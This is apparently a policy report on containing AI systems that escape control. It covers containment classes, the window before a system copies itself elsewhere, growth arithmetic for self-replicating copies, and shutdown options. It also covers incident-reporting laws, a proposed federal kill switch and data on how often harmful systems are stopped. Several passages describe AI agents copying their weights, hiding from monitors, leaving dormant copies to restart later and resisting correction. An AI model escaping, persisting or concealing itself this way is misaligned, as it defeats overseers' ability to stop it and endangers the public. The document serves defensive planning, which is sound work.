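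In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works to undermine human control. It adapts to what responders do, so they escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. In an accidental case, the harm is unintended. For example, many agents may react to one another faster than people can follow and use up a shared resource. Breaking the links between the agents ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly.

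He then sorts containment into three classes by how much of society's infrastructure it disrupts.

| Class | Disruption | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using another AI against the first | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval of certain steps |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
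| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

The distinction is useful because a measure designed for quick reset would be dangerous against a system that is waiting for the reset. But some cases fit it badly. Gruetzemacher's accidental category includes the slow loss of human skills and oversight through years of dependence on AI, but a circuit breaker needs a sudden event to react to. A self-copying agent that a criminal releases is also hard to classify, because the hostile intention belongs to a person who may release it again. Responders would have to find that person as well as the copies.

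Responders also have to know which kind of incident they are facing, but Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not include a way to tell. When they are unsure, starting with the adversarial rule is safer, with restrictions kept in place until someone has checked which kind of incident it is.

### The period before an escaped system has spread

Gruetzemacher calls the best time to act the "self-exfiltration window." In this period, a capable system has begun to operate independently but has no backup copies elsewhere, so it still depends on computers and networks that responders can identify. The window closes when copies are running in places that responders can't find or reach. After that, responders can no longer contain the system at a single site, even if the copies have not yet harmed anyone.

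He calls the window small but doesn't say how long it is. In the tests by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. OpenAI's pause rule allows up to an hour between a monitor's flag and a decision, so an agent like these could have made a copy or two before anyone decided to stop it. An alarm about a model copying its own weights to an outside machine should therefore cut the model's network connection automatically, and people can review the cutoff afterward.

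A lab's register of checkpoints should also list whom to call at each cloud company the lab uses. OpenAI took ten days in July to find one more checkpoint on its own systems, and searching another company's systems would be much harder.

After the window closes, the likely result is what Gruetzemacher calls a swarm, many agents of modest ability on cloud servers and consumer devices that together are difficult to eradicate. For his Class 1 measures, he assumes that the copies depend on infrastructure the authorities control, but he admits that a sophisticated system might have moved to equipment they can't easily target. Turning off large data centres would then badly harm their customers and leave many copies running.

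### Why the threat must go before the restrictions do

Containment can stop a system from acting without destroying it. Stored weights in a disconnected data centre do nothing, but the system may start again when the power and network return. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to remove the threat completely before they relax containment. Otherwise, he argues, they end up roughly where they started, having already suffered the full disruption of the shutdown.

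An adversarial system could make this worse by leaving dormant copies on other people's devices, set to restart when the restrictions end, or by trying to persuade the people removing it to stop. Gruetzemacher concedes that a restart from scattered devices might be extremely slow. But the system would have learned how people responded the first time.

Containment does more harm the longer it lasts. After a few days of disconnected networks, pressure to reopen them would be strong, and nobody could prove that no copy remained. Gruetzemacher allows recovery to begin while the AI system is contained but still intact, as long as the containment holds. He also suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" to check them or, in extreme cases, replacing the affected equipment.

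Reopening the network one part at a time would reduce the risk further. If responders watch each part before reopening the next, any surviving copies have time to multiply and become visible before they can reach the rest of the network. How long responders need to watch depends on how quickly the copies multiply.

### How a small remainder grows back

Suppose that 10 copies of an escaped agent are running and that their number doubles every six hours. After *t* hours the number is

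*copies = 10 × 2^(t / 6)*

If an AI system starts with 10 copies and the number doubles every six hours, there will be 160 copies after one day and 2,560 after two. Responders who act after two days instead of one have 16 times as many copies to find.

Suppose that at the end of the second day they remove 99% of the copies at once, leaving about 26. Getting back to 2,560 requires a hundredfold increase, which takes between six and seven doublings, or about 40 hours.

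| Share removed | Copies left | Time to return to 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 256 | 20 hours |
| 99% | About 26 | 40 hours |
| 99.9% | About 3 | 60 hours |

If a single search leaves a tenth as many copies, responders gain only another 20 hours. Repeated searches work much better, although removing half the copies in every six-hour period only keeps the number level. Removing 60% per period reduces 2,560 copies to roughly one in about nine days, and removing 90% does so in 30 hours. A team that can repeat a good search several times is therefore better than one that can carry out a nearly perfect search once. Keeping networks restricted between searches also helps, because fewer new copies appear.

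Nobody has measured a doubling time outside a test, and six hours is only an assumption. It would be roughly right if every copy tried to copy itself once an hour and 12% of attempts succeeded, a rate within the range that Air and colleagues found for models copying themselves. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for household devices. If it were two days, 26 copies would take about 13 days to become 2,560.

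The example also assumes that every copy keeps running, that none is noticed until the end of the second day, and that there is always another suitable machine. The last assumption can't hold for long, because after ten days the formula gives about 11 trillion copies, far more than there are computers. Real growth would slow much earlier, as copies ran out of machines with the right flaws and enough memory or began to compete for the same ones.

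Moving the model also takes time. The largest one that copied itself in the tests was about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that experts think moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. The transfer is less likely to be noticed at a company that moves large models every day, or on a television box that nobody monitors.

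Copies may also be less successful than the original. In the chain tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though the targets also changed. On the other hand, responders will probably find the most obvious copies first, so the last 1% will tend to be on machines whose owners are unaware of them or can't be reached.

If the agent uses an open-weight model, thousands of people may also have legitimate copies of the model, and any of them could launch another self-copying agent. So responders have to fix the flaws that let the agents spread.

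### Automatic stops in reactors, markets and power grids

Gruetzemacher argues that governments and companies could install circuit breakers for AI now with little political difficulty, because the breakers resemble safety mechanisms that people already accept.

| System | What triggers the stop | What stops | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | A measurement such as pressure passes its safe limit | The chain reaction | The plant's operators, after finding the cause |
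| US stock market | A steep fall in share prices, starting at 7% in a day for the S&P 500 index | Trading, usually for 15 minutes at first | The exchanges, under rules set in advance |
| Power grid | The frequency of the current moves too far from normal | Supply to some customers, or some generators | Grid operators, usually in stages |

These mechanisms work because engineers or regulators chose a quantity that an instrument can measure continuously and a limit that everyone knows beforehand. Nobody has to diagnose the cause before stopping the system. The organisation that runs the system also controls the switch and knows afterward whether the stop worked.

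The comparison is a good one for accidents like the online shop's doubled refunds, and a company that runs its own agents can copy much of this. The shop could measure refunds per hour and have a program cut off payments when the total passed a limit. An engineer would restore payments after finding the fault. Cloud companies could similarly halt a customer's agents if they started new machines at an unusual rate.

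The comparison with stock exchange circuit breakers fails for copies beyond the operator's reach. No instrument counts these copies, and no single switch can stop them all. Closing an exchange stops all trading there, but a copy that carries its own weights can keep running after its developer has shut everything down. This is more an objection to applying the comparison too widely than to Gruetzemacher's framework, which prescribes escalation rather than circuit breakers for a hostile swarm. But accidental incidents can also involve agents with many different owners. An automatic stop at one company would leave the others' agents running, unless the companies had agreed on a common trigger.

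After an automatic shutdown stops an agent, someone still has to deal with the agent's remaining access. Similarly, a nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends and can melt without cooling.

False alarms could also do more harm than in share trading, where a mistaken 15-minute halt is a nuisance. Disconnecting a country's data centres by mistake could interrupt hospitals and payments. For this reason Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2. He also wants breakers to fail safe, disconnecting the system if someone tampers with them. That is right for an agent that pays refunds, but disconnecting an agent that balances a power grid may be dangerous unless a person or a simpler program can take over immediately.

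### Shutting down the internet and other global measures

If copies had spread worldwide, a government might consider measures that affect everyone. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three: setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to create an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. He chose measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone.

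None of these options looks dependable. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports that the study found each to carry great uncertainty and catastrophic side effects, and that each could provoke nuclear retaliation. According to 112.ua's summary, Vermeer argues that the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that disconnecting it may be practically impossible. An electromagnetic pulse would damage the electronics that hospitals, water systems and responders need, and a copy on equipment outside its range would survive.

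One proposed AI tool is a hunter program that tracks down and deletes the rogue system. Another would fill computers with simple programs that compete with the rogue system for resources, though Vermeer is unsure they could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher observes that a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the system it was hunting. Its owners would then have a second powerful agent on other people's machines and would need a reliable way to stop it too. He thinks such tools would be more useful for removing copies after containment, because they can't immediately cut off the computers and power that the rogue system needs.

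A partial network shutdown is more plausible, and it could help without stopping all spread. In the growth example, if restrictions lengthened the doubling time from six hours to 24, removing 99% of the copies would give responders almost a week instead of 40 hours. But copies would continue to spread wherever networks stayed open, and a country that disconnected itself would still face them when it reconnected.

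The shutdown itself could cause enormous harm. Gruetzemacher expects that a few days without digital infrastructure could severely disrupt supply chains, and that Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Losing power would threaten patients on life support, and losing natural gas would be especially dangerous in a cold country in winter. Responders also need networks and electricity, so a shutdown might make the remaining copies harder to find.

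Under the threshold Gruetzemacher proposes for such decisions, a class of containment is justified when the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the containment would cause. If this means damage already done, containment would come too late for a system whose copies keep doubling. The 160 copies present at the end of the first day might have caused little harm, but a day later there would be 2,560. As with a pause at a laboratory, the comparison should use the harm that acting now would still prevent.

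He also wants governments to make shutdowns less harmful by preparing backup power and supplies of food and medicine in advance. Leaders who already have the legal power to order a shutdown would then be more willing to use it in time. This seems the most useful part of his framework, because the same preparations would help in an ordinary cyberattack or a natural disaster. But leaders who hesitate less would also be more likely to order a shutdown by mistake, so the preparations should come with better ways to verify an alarm.

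### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might reason in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each, between 11 and 14 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and asked them what to recommend to the President.

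The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

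In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks |

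The players recognised that these choices were incompatible, because a government that mobilised against China on the first day would find it very hard to ask for China's help a week later. This is a problem for plans that begin by classifying the incident, including Gruetzemacher's, because the correct classification may arrive after the best time to act. Some players suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

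In all four runs, players wanted to shut down infected machines and protect critical infrastructure by disconnecting it. They doubted that the government could do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies make and operate most of these machines, some of them abroad, so players wanted arrangements with those companies before a crisis. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. Players in two runs worried that such switches could harm security and civil rights, since whoever controls a switch could misuse it.

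They also wanted better ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and noted that most of the people able to do this are employed by private laboratories. Many thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn.

The exercise has clear limits as evidence. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only one of the 12 players in the third run was from government. The researchers wrote a scenario in which the agents had already spread worldwide, which partly explains the players' pessimism in the second turn. They also made small changes between runs. RAND analysts decided from the notes which issues had mattered most, and the report doesn't include the number of players who favoured each option.

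Most importantly for a response plan, the players did not have to carry out their decisions. They could recommend disconnecting a data centre without finding its owner, and Smith and colleagues did not measure how long that would take. The exercise is good evidence of what officials would want to know, but weak evidence about whether their measures would work. A more demanding version would have players phone real cloud companies and time how long it took to reach someone who could disconnect a machine.

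### When an incident counts as loss of control

Officials also need to agree on when to treat an incident as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold for this in AI companies' safety frameworks. It also found that governments and companies did not share a definition of loss of control or agree on its best warning signs.

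The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of such events and criteria for detecting them. It also recommends that governments track large computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, and give employees of AI companies protected ways to raise concerns. For developers, it recommends setting clear escalation rules, rehearsing them, and preparing rapid, flexible containment measures. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't specify what the threshold should be. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, which is a reason to set a low threshold.

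Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a graded definition that could help. The organisation, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reviewed 130 publications and drew 12 detailed scenarios from them. It compared these by severity, meaning how many people are harmed and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The result is a scale with three degrees:

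- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the economic damage that US agencies use to identify a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though still possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction.

Gruetzemacher reserves the term for catastrophes. This keeps attention on the worst outcomes, but it fits poorly with his Class 0, which includes incidents a developer can stop easily and without outside help. On Apollo's scale, such an incident is a deviation. The deleted databases and probably the Hugging Face intrusion would belong there too, so a company could use one scale for both everyday failures and the rare event it has to hand over to a government.

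Apollo's scale has a gap at the other end. Gruetzemacher points out that people could lose control permanently and survive, for example in a world where they had no real say. This outcome would be too permanent for Apollo's middle degree but not deadly enough for its highest.

Severity is also hard to judge at the start of an incident, when it matters most. Ten copies of an agent running on rented servers may have harmed nobody, so by severity alone they would count as a deviation. Persistence is the better guide in the first hours. Responders can check whether the agent is still running on machines they control, whether it has made a copy elsewhere, and whether the number of copies is rising. A confirmed copy on an outside machine that nobody can promptly shut down should be enough reason to call in the government and other companies, whatever the damage so far.

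## Legal deadlines for reporting and powers to order a stop

In the United States, the office that receives a developer's report of a dangerous AI incident usually has no power to stop the agent. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union also requires reports, and it can order a company to take a model off the market. A report may help other people protect themselves, but stopping the agent requires someone with both the authority and the means to shut it down.

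### Who must report, and how soon

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. The statutory text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text does not limit this duty to large developers, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as theirs.

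The law covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

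New York's RAISE Act describes deception by a model in the same words, as the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, her office said developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The state replaced the act's text in March 2026, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

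The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. For those models, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies how many days that means.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
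| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, including the same kind of deception | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, other serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | Little effect yet, because the EU has postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or later |
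| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning that the model was involved | Yes, though only signatories have accepted the code's deadlines |

### An intrusion discovered after seven weeks

Suppose that on 19 October 2026 a developer's agent breaks into another company's server during an internal hacking test and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt. The developer finds the intrusion in old logs on 7 December, seven weeks later.

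In California, the duty to report depends on how the agent got out. If it used an internet connection left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests, none of the four definitions fits and the developer doesn't have to report anything. If the agent hid its activity from the developer's monitors, the fourth definition may apply, and the report is due by 22 December. But the developer would first have to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. That exclusion probably doesn't cover a hacking test, which is meant to elicit attacks on a target, not deception of the tester, but a developer could argue otherwise.

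The developer has no duty in New York yet, because the law there takes effect in January. If it were already in force, its definition would raise the same questions, and the deadline would be 10 December.

The EU's code of practice fits this case better than its rules for high-risk systems, which do not cover an agent used only for hacking tests. Under the code, signatories must report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, in this case by 12 December. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that an intrusion by an unreleased model falls outside the rules. That argument would be much weaker if the model were already on sale in Europe.

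A developer could therefore lawfully avoid reporting a serious intrusion to any of the three authorities. Even when the law requires a report, the developer sends it to a public authority, not to the company whose records the agent copied. That company might have to rely on other laws, such as data breach laws, or on the developer's goodwill.

### Why a discovery clock does not penalise slow detection

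The longest lawful delay between an incident and its report has two parts:

*longest lawful delay = time to detect + reporting period*

Under California's 15-day limit, a developer that detects the intrusion after one day has until day 16 to report it, while the developer in the example has until day 64. Both comply if they report by then, and a developer that never searches its logs never has a deadline. Thorough monitoring may even look like a disadvantage, since it produces more incidents to report.

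In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline for notifying the victim would have roughly halved the time OpenAI took to notify Australia, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI detected the breach.

It is also unclear what a company must know before it counts as having discovered an incident. In May 2026, some OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission, but the company did not treat this as the start of a serious incident. If discovery means recognising that the events meet a legal definition, a company can know the facts for weeks before the reporting period begins. Under the code of practice, a developer that reads about an intrusion elsewhere has no reporting deadline until it learns that its own model took part.

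Still, starting the clock at the event would be worse. The 15 days would have run out on 3 November, more than a month before the developer knew about the intrusion. The developer would already have broken the law when it found out, which would give it an incentive to keep quiet or to stop searching old logs.

It would be better to keep the deadline running from discovery and add a separate duty to monitor agents and preserve their logs. The clock could also start when the developer has evidence that would lead a reasonable company to investigate, which is close to the first actionable signal. According to Goodwin, a California report must include the date of the incident. The listed contents do not include the date of discovery, but adding it would take almost no effort and would show how long detection took.

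### Existing powers to stop a system

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system or service. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are not among the seven. Neither law gives officials the authority to interrupt a model or specifies what the office that receives a report should do with it.

The EU has gone further by letting the European Commission, under Article 93 of the AI Act, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is strong for products on sale but poorly suited to an agent running inside a laboratory, since a company can't withdraw a model it has never released. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure.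 Perez points out that the people overseeing the system may use it, but no public authority can order them to.

Vietnam's law comes closer to an emergency power because state agencies may order a system's suspension after a serious incident. Developers must also act to correct, suspend or recall the system after such an incident.

Courts can also order a stop. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. Injunctions can be fast, and an English court has granted one against people the claimant could not identify. This might help a victim that does not know whose agents are attacking it. But an order only works if someone receives it and can carry it out. The victim also has to know that it needs an order, and the company in the example did not know for seven weeks.

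Orders to destroy a model are hard to verify. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, and an outsider could not easily have checked for another copy.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a federal power to shut down AI systems. They cited the Hugging Face intrusion, but Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

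The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers others a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so this deadline, too, would not include the time taken to detect the incident.

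Under the draft bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. One supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power to act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The draft is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident has occurred.

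However, its definition of an incident is broad. It includes interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That last category has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover events far less serious than what people usually mean by loss of control.

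A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department would then verify compliance through an audit or inspection. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day.

The draft might not apply to the intrusion that its sponsors cite, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this doubt and notes that OpenAI had not released the model involved. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which an agent arguably leaves when it attacks another company, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could resolve this by ending the exclusion once an agent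 affects a system outside the test. It would also have to cover unreleased models, which earn no revenue.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the House doesn't, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then have more influence, though, as chair of the House Democrats, who won a majority in November.

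A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Because this power could apply before any harm occurs, it might suit a laboratory's internal work better. As introduced, however, the bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision that would override only weaker state laws and expand incident reporting, but the bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

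### How often people have stopped harmful systems

Perez studied 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out what stops harmful AI systems in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each entry under the same written rules. They recorded whether anything had stopped the system, what had stopped it, and whether it could have been stopped. An apology did not count as a stop, and neither did withdrawing the system after the harm was complete.

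The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the cases Perez kept, and on whether a stop was possible in about 60%. He resolved the disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

Perez counted 1,213 incidents after excluding those in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing had stopped the system. In the other 241, a company, public agency or court usually stopped it, and an automatic cutoff inside the system did so in only 32.

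People stopped the more autonomous systems more often.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 17.6% |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 22.9% |
| Agentic | 120 | 31.7% |

The odds of a stop are the share of incidents with a stop divided by the share without one. Comparing agentic with non-agentic systems gives

*odds ratio = (0.317 / 0.683) / (0.176 / 0.824) ≈ 2.2*

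Agentic systems were more often involved in physical harm, which people tended to stop less often than other harm when the systems were equally autonomous. After Perez adjusted for the type of harm, the odds ratio rose to about 3.1. This is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean that people stopped agentic systems three times as often. The unadjusted shares, 31.7% and 17.6%, differ by a factor of about 1.8.

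The result is weak evidence about software agents. Perez counted any system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps with little supervision, a definition that includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Two-thirds of the agentic incidents involved physical harm. A regulator can suspend a car company's permit, but it may have no similar power over an agent running on rented servers. The records also end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Perez cautions that the two models agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what had stopped it.

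Only two of the 1,213 cases involved a system that resisted interruption. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case is clear evidence that a system understood an attempt to shut it down and tried to prevent it.

### What reported incidents cannot show

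The public database cannot give a true rate of resistance or of failed stops, because it does not count all the occasions on which a system began to misbehave. An agent that successfully hides from its monitors will not appear in it, so the two cases do not show that resistance is rare. The database probably also leaves out many successful stops, since there may be nothing to report if an engineer stops an agent before it does any harm. The 80% figure therefore does not show that attempts to stop AI systems usually fail.

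Agentic systems may have the higher figure because companies and regulators watch autonomous machines more closely, because such machines have a clearer owner, or because journalists are more likely to report an agentic incident when someone intervenes. A stop rate also doesn't measure speed, so it cannot show how many stops came before the harm became irreversible.

Perez also examined 632 incidents in which a stop was possible in principle but nobody had a way to carry it out. He judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of them, though this total depends partly on his decision to treat fake images and similar content as a legal problem. In 30 of the 35 agentic cases, technical means were missing instead. These cases are few, but they suggest that giving officials the power to stop an agent will achieve little unless developers also have to build and maintain a working control.

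### The case for mandatory stopping powers

The best argument for letting public officials order a stop is that they could fully weigh the harm to outsiders, which a developer may underestimate when deciding whether to halt its own work.

The United States also had to improvise in June 2026, when the government used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. A law written for emergencies could specify the evidence an official needs to issue an order, allow narrower orders and set out how a company may resume service.

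A government order would still be too slow for many incidents. A Secretary would have had to learn of the problem, consult two other officials and identify the right system, and would probably have been too late to protect OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July. The requirement to maintain a working shutdown control could help much sooner, because the developer's own staff could use the control.

### Mistaken orders, dependent users and copies abroad

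An official might order a shutdown because of a false alarm or for political reasons. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the administration of the day would decide when to use the power. Under the House draft, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force during that time, and if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request is denied. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the request was decided, though the company could also go to a federal appeals court.

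Pausing the order during an appeal would defeat its purpose in a real emergency. Perez proposes a better protection, which is that each order should state its reasons and the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still necessary. The House draft sets no expiry date for orders and no standard for a restart. Perez also warns that someone could impersonate an official, so companies need a secure way to verify an order before obeying it.

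A correct shutdown order can also harm people who rely on the system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. The draft bill requires the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders. It would be safer to require officials to consider suspending one account or ability before ordering a full shutdown. Hospitals and other essential users should also have a tested alternative, since a model can fail without any government order.

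Copies outside the jurisdiction are harder to stop, because an order to an American company cannot shut down a copy that a stranger is running abroad. It also cannot cancel keys that an agent has already stolen. Courts disagree about how far their orders should extend. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

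Voluntary cooperation can fill some of the gap. After the Conficker worm began spreading in 2008, security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Governments could agree in advance whom to call in each country and what evidence that country would need before acting.

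A domestic stop order could still prevent copies from leaving the country if officials issued it early enough. The House draft counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario, so the Secretary could act before the model first copied itself elsewhere. That would work only if the company reported the access within minutes or hours, but the draft gives it 15 days.
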